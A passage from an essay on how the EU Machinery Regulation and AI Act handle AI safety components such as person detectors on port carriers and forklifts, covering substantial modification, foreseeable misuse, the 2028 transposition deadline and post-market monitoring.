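The definition of a "substantial modification" is less helpful. It covers only changes that the manufacturer neither foresaw nor planned, that create a hazard or increase a risk, and that require either new protective devices involving changes to the safety control system or extra stability or strength. A planned monthly update does not qualify, even if it makes the person detector worse. The manufacturer's other duties still apply, but a port that repeated its analysis only after a "substantial modification" might not repeat it for years.

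The regulation partly covers people who change their behaviour. Manufacturers must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which includes unintended uses that result from readily predictable human behaviour. Walking in front of a carrier because it always stops would arguably qualify. But the manufacturer makes that judgement before the sale, when the habit has not yet developed.

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI that were also due to apply to AI safety components in machines. In July 2026, the EU removed machinery from the part of the Act where those requirements apply directly, through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the European Commission must write the requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Until standards for AI exist under that regulation, manufacturers may use those developed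 for the AI Act.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation that this leaves workers facing two years of uncertainty. They describe a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague, with no record that would let a safety representative find out why. They are right that a standard can explain how to meet a legal duty but can't create one.

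The two-year gap is a limited loss, because machinery would probably have had to wait anyway. The same amendment postponed the high-risk requirements for other AI-equipped products to the same date, 2 August 2028. The concern about records is stronger. The Machinery Regulation requires data on safety-related decisions, but only so that a manufacturer can demonstrate compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request. That provision would not give the safety representative in the example a right to the data.

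What the Commission writes will matter more than the delay. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, it must carry over the AI Act's main technical requirements and four further articles, including those on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Monitoring after sale bears most directly on adaptation, because a detector can pass every test its manufacturer runs before selling it and later begin to miss people in rain capes.
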